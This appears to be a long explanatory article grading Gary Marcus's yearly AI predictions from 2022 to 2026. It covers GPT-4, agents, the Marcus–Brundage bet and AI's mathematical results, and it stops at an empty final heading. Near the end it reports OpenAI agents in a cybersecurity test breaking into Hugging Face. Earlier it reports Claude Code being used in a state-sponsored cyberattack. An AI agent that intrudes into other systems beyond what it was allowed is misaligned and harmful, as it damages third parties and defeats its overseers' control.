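# Gary Marcus's yearly AI predictions and how they have been graded

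## What does Marcus predict each year, and how does he grade himself?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on large amounts of text that underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* reports that he is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016. According to Fortune (2025), he has warned about the limits of LLMs since 2019 and about a financial bubble around them since 2023. Around each new year, he publishes a list of AI predictions in his Substack newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, and grades the previous list himself. He usually gives himself high marks, but some outside readers have scored the same predictions much lower.

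### The view behind the lists

Most of the predictions follow from a technical claim and an economic one. The technical claim is about scaling, which means improving a model by using more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, the 2022 essay that began the series, Marcus wrote that scaling would be useful, "but only to a point". He argued that an LLM cannot build an internal model of how the world works, and that a larger LLM of the same design couldn't either. It would therefore keep hallucinating (presenting false statements as fact).

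Marcus thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. He expects it to come from systems with more built-in structure, explicit knowledge and tools for reasoning, such as neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic. He also accepts that LLMs improve. In an essay written while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, a successor to the model behind ChatGPT, he guaranteed that "minds will be blown".

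He set out the economic claim in August 2023, in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* Investors were valuing AI companies as if they expected trillion-dollar markets, while revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. Marcus thought programmers would remain customers because they have the training to find and fix a model's errors. He was less sure that other people would, and mentioned a lawyer whom a judge had reprimanded for relying on ChatGPT's legal research. He reasoned that if nobody could fix hallucinations, generative AI would probably not earn a trillion dollars a year, and the valuations would have to fall.

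Marcus argues that competition makes the problem worse. He saw little sign of a moat, a lasting advantage that stops competitors from copying a company's product and undercutting its price. In March 2024, in *It’s been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, he wrote that other developers were catching up with OpenAI and that price wars would probably follow.

Marcus's prediction that the bubble will burst rests on assumptions about how customers and investors will behave, as well as on his claim that LLMs hallucinate. Customers may pay for a tool that makes mistakes, and investors may fund a company for years while it loses money. The clearest error he has admitted concerns investors.

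### The seven predictions about GPT-4

Marcus published the first list on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before OpenAI released GPT-4. He called its items "dark predictions". In condensed form, they were:

1. GPT-4 would still be "a bull in a china shop", making a significant number of stupid errors that nobody could fully foresee.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would remain unreliable. It would solve many individual items from older benchmarks but trip up in longer and more complex scenarios, and its medical advice would not be trustworthy.
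3. Fluent hallucinations would remain common and easy to induce. The model's guardrails would be too weak in some cases and too strict in others, and bad actors would eventually replicate much of GPT-4 without any guardrails.
4. Developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software, such as a database or a virtual assistant.
5. It would not be AGI. Without external aids it would not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. It would not drive a car reliably, or give a humanoid robot anything like the versatility of Rosie, the robot housekeeper in *The Jetsons*.
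6. Alignment, the problem of making a machine do what people want, would remain unsolved. People would discover concealed bias in the model within days or months.
7. LLMs would turn out to be at most a part of the route to AGI. Within a decade, "maybe much less", the field would move from pure scaling to combining LLMs with many other techniques.

Most of the first six are predictions that the status quo will continue. They also depend on words such as "significant", "common" and "reliably", for which Marcus gave no threshold. A model that hallucinated half as often as its predecessor would still satisfy the third. The fifth is more definite because someone could in principle test it by having GPT-4 play against Cicero. The seventh covers up to ten years, and Marcus added a flourish about what historians would write in 2043.

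Marcus gave his first verdict on 15 March 2023, the day after the release, writing in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures* that "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure". He credited the model with astonishing results on standardized tests such as the LSAT and the SAT, and noted that it already had several commercial adopters, including the education nonprofit Khan Academy. But he found that it still had the old problems with truthfulness and reliability, and judged the improvement over GPT-3.5 to be only quantitative. The early adopters count against his fourth prediction unless "reliably" is read strictly.

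Marcus's later grades were brief. In August 2024 he wrote that "essentially all" seven predictions had proven correct and had held for every LLM since. At New Year 2025 he wrote that they had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with number seven "still pending". The second grade was more careful, because the seventh prediction was about the next decade and could hardly have come true in two years.

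Later in 2025, shortly before GPT-5 appeared, Marcus reissued the list as *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*. He told readers that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5", trimmed a few lines and changed almost nothing else. "I was right on the money then", he added. The trimmed lines included the warning about medical advice and the forecast that bad actors would copy the model. He also added a mention of agents to the fourth prediction. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Marcus could reuse the text almost whole, which supports his view that the same kinds of fault persist from one model to the next. It also shows that the wording depends little on how good a model is, because "unreliable" can describe both a system that fails half the time and one that fails one time in a hundred.

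### The lists for 2024, 2025 and 2026

Marcus tweeted his predictions for 2024 on 10 March, more than two months into the year. The tweet listed seven predictions of a few words each, including that AI companies would fight price wars and that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations. He argued for the same ideas at greater length in Substack essays during 2023 and 2024, often with more hedging. In his birthday post for GPT-4, also from March 2024, he wrote that models "might be reaching a plateau", whereas in the tweet he flatly ruled out a massive advance.

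At New Year 2025, Marcus published a much longer list, *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. This was the only year he sorted his items by confidence: seventeen high, six medium and two "low confidence, but worth discussing". The high group included the prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and the low group included a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role. The count of 25 is not exact, because one of the seventeen is a pledge to stand by three predictions he had made shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

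For 2026, Marcus went back to a short list without confidence levels, "Six or seven predictions for AI 2026". He had published it by 22 December 2025, when the blog post *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025) discussed it. He predicted, for instance, that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product". The count is uncertain because the last item is about the other predictions, which he expected to do less well than those of the year before.

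### How he grades

Marcus thinks forecasters should be held accountable for their past predictions. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he complained that Musk had "quietly" moved a forecast of superhuman AI from 2025 to 2027, and that most journalists had not bothered to check. Marcus is more open about his own predictions, reviewing the old list in the post that introduces the new one. When he repeated his AGI prediction for 2026, he labelled it a holdover.

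Marcus reviews his predictions informally, without resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether a prediction came true. He predicted "modest" profits without naming a sum, so at the end of the year he had to decide what counted as modest. A few predictions do contain numbers, such as his forecast that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025, but he did not say whose count he would use. He also gives no numerical probabilities. "High confidence" might mean 80% or 99%, so a reader cannot tell how much a single miss in that group should count against him. In the 2025 post he did mention that the forecasting platform Metaculus was setting up a page for his predictions.

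Marcus's review of 2024 was his most detailed. He wrote that his predictions had held up "by and large, with some caveats", and that all seven items in the March tweet were "pretty much right on the money". He noted a possible exception for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. As evidence, he cited the many models at about GPT-4's level, the price war among their makers and the absence of GPT-5. He also wrote that businesses had adopted AI far less than most people expected, and that most of the companies involved had lost money, apart from hardware makers such as Nvidia.

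He then went through some fifteen further claims, a few of them decades old. He counted these among his successes:

- Pure scaling had begun to run out, judging by what industry insiders were saying in November and December.
- LLMs still had the weaknesses in reasoning, factuality and compositionality (building new meanings from known parts) that he had described in 2022 and in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.
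- Researchers were again reporting trouble with distribution shift, where a model does badly on inputs unlike its training data. He had written about this since 1998.
- There had been deaths associated with chatbots, as he had predicted in December 2022. He cited 2023 and, it seemed, a further incident in 2024.
- Generative AI was increasingly corrupting the internet.
- LLMs had not markedly improved commercial assistants such as Amazon's Alexa.
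- Sora, OpenAI's video generator, still got physics wrong.

He also took credit for the spread of his ideas and phrases. More people now said that AI might be "hitting a wall", spoke of "diminishing returns" from scaling, or treated scaling laws (formulas relating a model's size and training to its performance) as generalizations that might stop holding. This is weaker evidence than the rest because it shows that Marcus was early to an opinion that became common, but not that the opinion was right.

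Marcus chose these older claims himself, after the fact, from more than two decades of writing, so the review can't be used to calculate a hit rate. It does include misses, one of which he stated bluntly.

Marcus wrote, "I was flat out wrong about investors." He had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding, let alone one that valued it at more than $150 billion. In August 2023 he had doubted that the company could justify a valuation of $29 billion, less than a fifth of the later figure.

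The admission is milder than the forecast he had made. In August 2024, Marcus wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he regretted having just predicted a 2025 collapse in an essay for *WIRED*, because he now expected it sooner. "It’s going to be days or weeks from now, not months", he wrote, and a few paragraphs later he called it likely before the end of the year. As evidence of his reliability, he cited the GPT-4 list and the March tweet, every item of which, he said, had "held firm" with more than four months of the year to go. The collapse did not come, and his New Year review has no entry for this prediction, which was more specific and checkable than almost anything in the tweet.

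Marcus gave himself partial credit for predicting that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. He called the prediction "overstated but not entirely off the mark", since many people were still enthusiastic. Only weeks earlier, he had declared in a December 2024 essay for *WIRED*, quoted in the blog post *The Generative A.I. Grouch*, that "2024 has been the year of AI disillusionment".

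Marcus was also partly wrong about misinformation. AI-generated falsehoods had spread, as he warned in December 2022, but he said their effects had so far been "less than I feared".

The last admission concerns Marcus's 2023 suggestion that people might someday see OpenAI as the WeWork of AI, after the office-rental firm whose valuation collapsed. He repeated the idea in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had huge operating losses, its competitors were catching up, and Meta was giving away similar technology for free. Carrigan (2024) quotes this passage at length in *Will OpenAI go the way of WeWork?* He found the comparison overstated, because OpenAI had a remarkable if flawed product, but thought the structural argument deserved to be taken seriously. At New Year 2025 Marcus reported that the prediction "has not been confirmed" and that OpenAI was "far from out of the woods", with no profit expected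 before 2029. It is hard to see what could have made him mark the prediction wrong, since "might someday" has no deadline and the prediction can stay pending for as long as the company exists.

His review of the 2025 predictions was far shorter, a single paragraph at the top of the 2026 list. This time he gave a score, writing that "by my count" sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions had proved correct. He did not say which one had failed, or how many of the eight lower-confidence predictions had proved correct.

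## How did the 25 predictions for 2025 turn out?

Marcus's seventeen high-confidence predictions did about as well as he says. He counted sixteen as correct, and a check of each against the evidence found fifteen right and two partly right. The other eight predictions did worse. He does not seem to have graded those eight or said which of the seventeen he counted as a miss.

### The high-confidence predictions

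The table lists all seventeen in shortened form. Several items combine two or three claims, and "partly right" means one claim was correct and another was not.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | Right | No system matched people across nearly all intellectual tasks |
| No single system solves more than four of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Right | AI could perhaps do one |
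| AI models earn modest profits or none; chipmakers do well | Right | OpenAI lost billions while Nvidia prospered |
| US consumers get little regulatory protection; the world looks increasingly to Europe | Partly right | The US deregulated, but the EU moved to delay some of its own rules |
| AI safety institutes have little legal power to stop dangerous models | Right | The British and American institutes could test models but not block them |
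| Unreliability persists | Right | OpenAI still warned ChatGPT users to check important information |
| Hallucinations persist | Right | OpenAI's o3 gave false answers to a third of the questions in one test |
| Reasoning errors persist | Right | o3 scored 3% on a set of puzzles that people can solve |
| Agents attract hype but stay unreliable outside narrow uses | Right | Agents did well at coding and poorly at most office work |
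| No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie | Right | The company 1X took orders for a home robot, for delivery in 2026 |
| OpenAI previews products months before wide release | Partly right | o3 took four months to arrive, but GPT-5 came out on the day of its announcement |
| AI replaces few if any radiologists | Right | Hospitals were still short of radiologists |
| Driverless cars run in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather | Right | Waymo served a handful of US metropolitan areas, though Baidu also ran driverless taxis in China |
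| Copyright lawsuits continue | Right | Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion, and other suits went on |
| Power use rises, and few companies disclose theirs | Right | Google and Mistral were among the few to publish figures |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | Right | US unemployment stayed below 5% |
| Three earlier predictions about o3 | Right | Two came true before the year began |

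Marcus's one miss was probably one of the two predictions that came out partly right, and the one about regulation seems more likely. He was right about the United States, where President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 and signed an order against state AI laws in December. But there was little sign that the world was looking increasingly to Europe, and by November the European Commission was proposing to postpone some of the strictest rules in its AI Act.

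The AGI prediction was a reply to Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In her yearly review of AI forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a similar statement by Musk as mostly false, adding that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Marcus had also expected people to weaken the definition of AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen arguably did so when he declared that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was AGI. According to *OpenAI’s o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, Cowen wrote a day later that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it that.

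The predictions about unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors are nearly the same prediction, but they count as three in Marcus's score, and all three were right. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it published a test in which the model gave false answers to about a third of questions about people, roughly twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. o3 also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, had expected a smart person to score over 95% without training.

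Models still made these errors while becoming much more capable. The commentator Zvi, in *o3, Oh My*, reported that o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 25%. Marcus's three predictions, like those about GPT-4, were worded loosely enough to be compatible with such gains.

### Agents and profits

Marcus expected agents to be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". They were indeed hyped. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that they had fallen far short. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website.

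Newport interviewed Marcus and shares much of his scepticism, but people with less of a stake in the argument found similar problems. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member at the research group Epoch AI describes asking Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, to analyse data and write an article about the results. The draft had so many faults of style and accuracy that the staff member would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied part of an article into Substack but handled the footnotes badly.

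Coding was the exception. Newport calls Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex "impressively adept" at multi-step programming problems. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes Planned Obsolescence, cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the programming tasks that take a human expert five hours. Marcus made an exception for narrow uses, which covers coding if programming counts as narrow. Programming is only one kind of work, but software is a very large industry, so the exception is bigger than his wording suggests.

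Marcus was also right about profits. He told Nick Lichtenberg in an August interview, *‘It’s almost tragic’* (2025), that OpenAI had reported $1 billion in revenue for July but was still not profitable. The company reportedly had an operating loss of nearly $8 billion in the first half of the year.

Revenue grew very fast, though. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion within a year. It reached $30.5 billion. She suspects the starting figure was too low, but even if it was really $6.4 billion, as her friend estimated, revenue grew almost fivefold. Anthropic's alone went from $1 billion to $9 billion, according to figures collected by a commenter on Remmelt and Marcus's *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (this Marcus is not Gary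 Marcus).

Gary Marcus predicted modest profits, not modest revenue, so this revenue growth doesn't count against his prediction. But it does weaken his argument for it, which rested partly on his doubt that many customers other than programmers would keep paying.

### The predictions about o3

Marcus posted his three predictions about o3 an hour before OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024. Their gist is fairly clear from *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* (Marcus, 2024), where he discussed them the next day. He predicted that people would be amazed by the demonstration but would not get to test the model themselves, and that it would work reliably on some kinds of problem but not others.

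On the day OpenAI announced o3, before Marcus wrote his 2025 list, people were already amazed by it and the public had no access to it, so only his claim about reliability was still a forecast. Marcus had noticed that nearly everything OpenAI showed involved mathematics, coding or IQ-style puzzles, where a developer can generate large amounts of practice data in advance. He saw no evidence that o3 could work reliably on open-ended problems. The low score on ARC-AGI-2 and the false answers about people fit that view. In April he also argued, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, that OpenAI's original results were hard to reproduce.

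### The eight predictions he did not tally

Three of these were right, three were partly right, one was wrong and one is too vague to grade. Marcus said only that some of them "could" or "may well" happen. A prediction worded that way can't fail, so it is fairer to ignore the hedge and count the prediction as right if the event happened and wrong if it didn't.

Marcus was right that o3 would not be widely adopted. According to figures Altman gave in August, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), 7% of ChatGPT's Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of its free users used any reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5. The figures don't cover companies. Marcus had expected price and doubts about robustness to hold people back. That was reasonable in December 2024, when o3's best results on Chollet's original puzzles had cost thousands of dollars per task. But OpenAI cut the model's price by 80% in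 June, and Willison's explanation for the low usage is that few people ever used the menu for switching models.

Marcus was also right that Sora would still have trouble with physics. OpenAI said that Sora 2, released in September 2025, was more physically accurate but still made plenty of mistakes.

The third success was his low-confidence prediction that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025. By this he meant a huge leap in every area, "as judged by community consensus", so a model merely named GPT-5 would not prove him wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and many people were disappointed, partly because the system that chose which version of the model should answer a question broke down for part of a day. OpenAI admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and Altman said the company had "totally screwed up" the release. Marcus told Lichtenberg that GPT-5 was not a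 terrible model but "not the quantum leap" that people had expected. Even after the system was repaired, there was no consensus that GPT-5 was the kind of leap Marcus had described.

His prediction about moats was partly right. He expected American and Chinese models to converge, and they did to a considerable extent. According to Taylor, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model that scored about as well as o3 by the last quarter of 2025. In December Marcus wrote that OpenAI had "lost a lot of its lead". He also expected some European systems to reach roughly the same level, but Mistral, the leading European developer, did not.

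The evidence on business use is mixed. Marcus predicted that companies would keep experimenting with AI but be tentative about putting it into large-scale production. Lichtenberg cited an MIT survey in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, but he also reported that the bank UBS saw adoption expanding far beyond expectations. A fivefold rise in revenue is hard to explain if customers were only experimenting, although some of that money came from individual subscribers.

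Marcus's low-confidence prediction of a large AI-assisted cyberattack came closer to coming true than his confidence level suggested. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations, and that the AI had carried out most of the attack. The attackers got into only a few of their targets, so whether the attack was "large-scale" depends on whether one counts attempts or damage. Nothing much worse seems to have happened. Taylor rated as "likely false" a prediction that AI would become capable in 2025 of causing an incident with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths.

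Marcus was wrong to suggest that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of the major AI companies started to fall. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $500 billion a year later. Anthropic's valuation almost tripled between March and September 2025, from $61.5 billion to $183 billion. In August, the S&P 500 lost $1 trillion in value after the release of GPT-5 and the MIT survey, and Marcus told Lichtenberg, "We are off the cliff." The fall did not last, and Marcus had misjudged investors for the second year in a row.

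The remaining prediction was that neurosymbolic AI would become "much more prominent". There is no agreed measure of prominence, and people disagree about which systems count as neurosymbolic. At the end of the year, Marcus described neurosymbolic AI as "starting to rise", a weaker claim than his prediction.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The prediction about the ten tasks is the easiest on the list to check, because it came with a published set of requirements. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 and expects rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the following by the end of 2027:

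1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive, including things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
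5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
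10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, and Marcus about 9%. They added that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025.

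A panel of judges will have broad discretion. They may credit AI with a task that nobody has bothered to attempt, provided it is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men also narrowed the tenth task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. An AI must now succeed on each of 20 papers from different areas, whose proofs should build on mathematics already in computer-checkable libraries.

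For 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor graded this "Correct", the only one of his 25 predictions she graded. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but could not do any four of the ten. Many of the other forecasts in her review had overestimated AI. For instance, she marked as false the forecasts that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics and that AI would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the best result she cited was 37.2%. She warned that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot of AI.

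No one seems to have published a count of how many of the tasks AI can do as of late 2026, but it can clearly do more of them than it could a year earlier. It has improved most in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and that formal proof checkers had verified them. That makes the tenth task look achievable, although the bet requires success on existing papers rather than new results. There is also a serious case that AI's mathematical discoveries meet the ninth, if the judges accept mathematics as science and are satisfied that humans contributed little.

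The predictions about code and games are harder to grade. Early in 2026, agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the results as imperfect, and the task in Marcus's prediction requires bug-free code. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a person years or decades. For 90% reliability, it predicts a project length closer to hours or days. In games, Anthropic's model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. Agents using software built for the newer *Slay the Spire 2* won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels up.

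AI is weakest at writing. In August Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor, which makes success at the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks very unlikely for now and casts doubt on the obituaries. By a rough count, AI can probably do two of the tasks (novels and proofs) and can't do two others (prize-winning books and screenplays). The remaining six depend on how strictly the judges read words such as "reliably", "engaging" and "almost any". A total above four is now plausible, so the prediction, which was safe for 2025, would be risky for 2026. Brundage's position is still difficult, because if AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight of the other tasks.

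## How do the predictions for 2026 stand in December 2026?

Marcus's 2026 predictions are doing well on technology and politics but badly on finance. By early December, five of the first six looked right, the exception being his claim that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble. He does not seem to have reviewed the list or published one for 2027 yet, but he had posted the 2026 list by 22 December 2025, so both may appear within weeks.

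| Prediction for 2026 | Standing in early December | What could change by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Right so far | Very little for 2026; 2027 is open |
| Humanoid home robots are mostly demos | Right so far | Very little, since a late launch would still be small |
| No country takes a decisive lead in generative AI | Right so far | Only a breakthrough that rivals clearly could not match |
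| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI escalates | Probably right, but hard to measure | Nothing likely |
| 2025 becomes known as the year of the peak bubble | Wrong on a plain reading | Nothing, because prices went higher in 2026 |
| The backlash against AI grows and reaches the US midterms | Right | Only a side prediction about President Trump |
| This list does less well than the last one | Probably right | Marcus's own grading |

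Marcus's seventh prediction, that he would do worse than in 2025, was likely to come true from the start. He gave himself sixteen out of seventeen for 2025, or 94%, and with only six other predictions for 2026, a single miss lowers his score to 83%. He expected to do worse because AI research had become more fluid and open-minded, which he called "a happy reason". But the probable miss concerns investors, whom he had also misjudged in 2024 and 2025, rather than research.

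### Whether AGI has arrived

Marcus doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with him about AGI, but some did. At the end of August, Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars but got no reply. Altman told an interviewer that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, but he now thought it might happen.

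The most striking evidence for rapid progress came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky also wrote that, before the proof, people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

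On the same day, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on its time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and METR estimates that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

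Epoch AI's results, published three days earlier in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, support Marcus. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

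These findings are compatible, because METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, as mathematical proofs are, while Epoch's tasks also require judgement about which results matter and whether a draft is good enough to publish. If AGI has to match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, systems that fail at ordinary research work are not AGI, and Marcus is right about 2026. Musk's version fails too, since Epoch's tasks are digital. But Tyler Cowen was willing to call o3 AGI in April 2025, and by that looser standard AGI arrived before 2026.

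Marcus's own argument from the Riemann proof is weaker. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the AI for months. Marcus reasoned that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. That does not follow, because mathematicians often need collaborators too, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Alpöge also said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

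Marcus added that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and had not yet taught mathematicians any general lessons. The page count was a joke by Alpöge, who admitted the next day that the true figure was about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Marcus's broader complaint is better supported, since Alpöge released the proof only as computer code and mathematicians are struggling to learn anything from it. Still, the organizations behind Lean, the language the proof is written in, have confirmed that it is correct.

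Marcus also has a stake in how much credit Alpöge deserves, because the ninth task in his bet with Miles Brundage is a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human involvement. In September he said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. That count looked low even then, given the formal proofs that agents were already producing, and it looks even lower after November.

The 2027 half of the prediction is much riskier. If METR's trend continued to the end of 2027, the time horizon would reach roughly 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks. Marcus could still be right about AGI, because the time horizon measures mostly software tasks at a 50% success rate. His prediction would then depend on AI staying weak at the kind of work Epoch tested.

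### Agents, scaling and Claude Code

At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable". The claim still held in 2026, but the problem changed. The typical complaint in 2025 was that an agent couldn't finish a simple job. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

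Marcus treats such incidents as further evidence that AI is unreliable. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) described the so-called rogue AI as "really just bad software" and suggested renaming LLMs "Large Liability Modules". An agent that breaks into another company's computers is certainly unreliable, but he had earlier argued that agents could do too little to be worth the money, and these agents were dangerous because they could do a great deal.

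His claim about diminishing returns from scaling fared worse in 2026. In December 2025, he wrote that many people would agree AI had reached the point of diminishing returns. Since then, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR has reported very fast growth in the tasks models can complete. Marcus can reply that he meant pure scaling, and that the recent gains came from other sources.

He makes this argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which he praises in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. According to Marcus, its core is largely a big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that follows fixed rules. He thinks the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognized it at once. He concludes that Claude Code "isn’t better because of scaling. It’s better because it is neurosymbolic", and that Anthropic has taken the approach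 he had been urging on the field for 25 years.

Marcus is partly right. The rules around a model can determine which tools it may use and what happens when a step fails, and both matter a great deal in practice. The Riemann proof also fits his description, since a neural network helped to find it and a symbolic program checked it. But he understates the model's contribution. He cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing the Claude 5.5 family, which would be an odd use of money if most of the performance came from the program around the model. A fair test would be to run an old model inside the new program and a new model inside the old one, and compare the results.

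One of Marcus's readers, who uses Claude Code, disputed the praise in a comment on his newsletter. The reader wrote that Claude Code can write code but can't program very well, citing a single function more than 3,000 lines long. The reader added that it has no understanding of what it is doing, "neurosymbolic or not".

This bears on his prediction that work on neurosymbolic AI and world models would escalate. (A world model is an internal representation of how an environment works, which a system can use to predict the effects of its actions.) If every LLM that runs code or follows a program's rules counts as neurosymbolic, the neurosymbolic half is clearly right, because nearly every developer now builds agents. That definition also made it a very safe prediction, and a narrower one would make it more informative but harder to grade. The world-model half was fairly safe too, since Yann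 LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, was already leaving Meta in late 2025 to start a world-model company.

### Home robots and the race between countries

Marcus said that Tesla's Optimus and the robots of the company Figure were likely to remain demos, and that getting such machines to work in people's homes would be "very very hard". The best evidence from 2026 comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who told Marcus in September that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person, and that progress was slow. Brooks has been sceptical for years, and his remark covers all humanoid robots, including those in factories. Still, a useful home robot would have been hard to miss. The company 1X had promised to deliver its home robot in 2026, but Marcus's prediction of "very little product" could still hold even if it ships some.

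He was also right that no country would take a decisive lead. American companies still had the strongest models in early December, with the best Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) some months behind. That lead did not stop Chinese developers from affecting the American companies' business, and Marcus wrote in October that Chinese open-weight models had forced price wars. "Decisive" has no agreed meaning, and a reader who expects a lead of a few months to grow quickly could grade this prediction differently.

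### The backlash and the midterms

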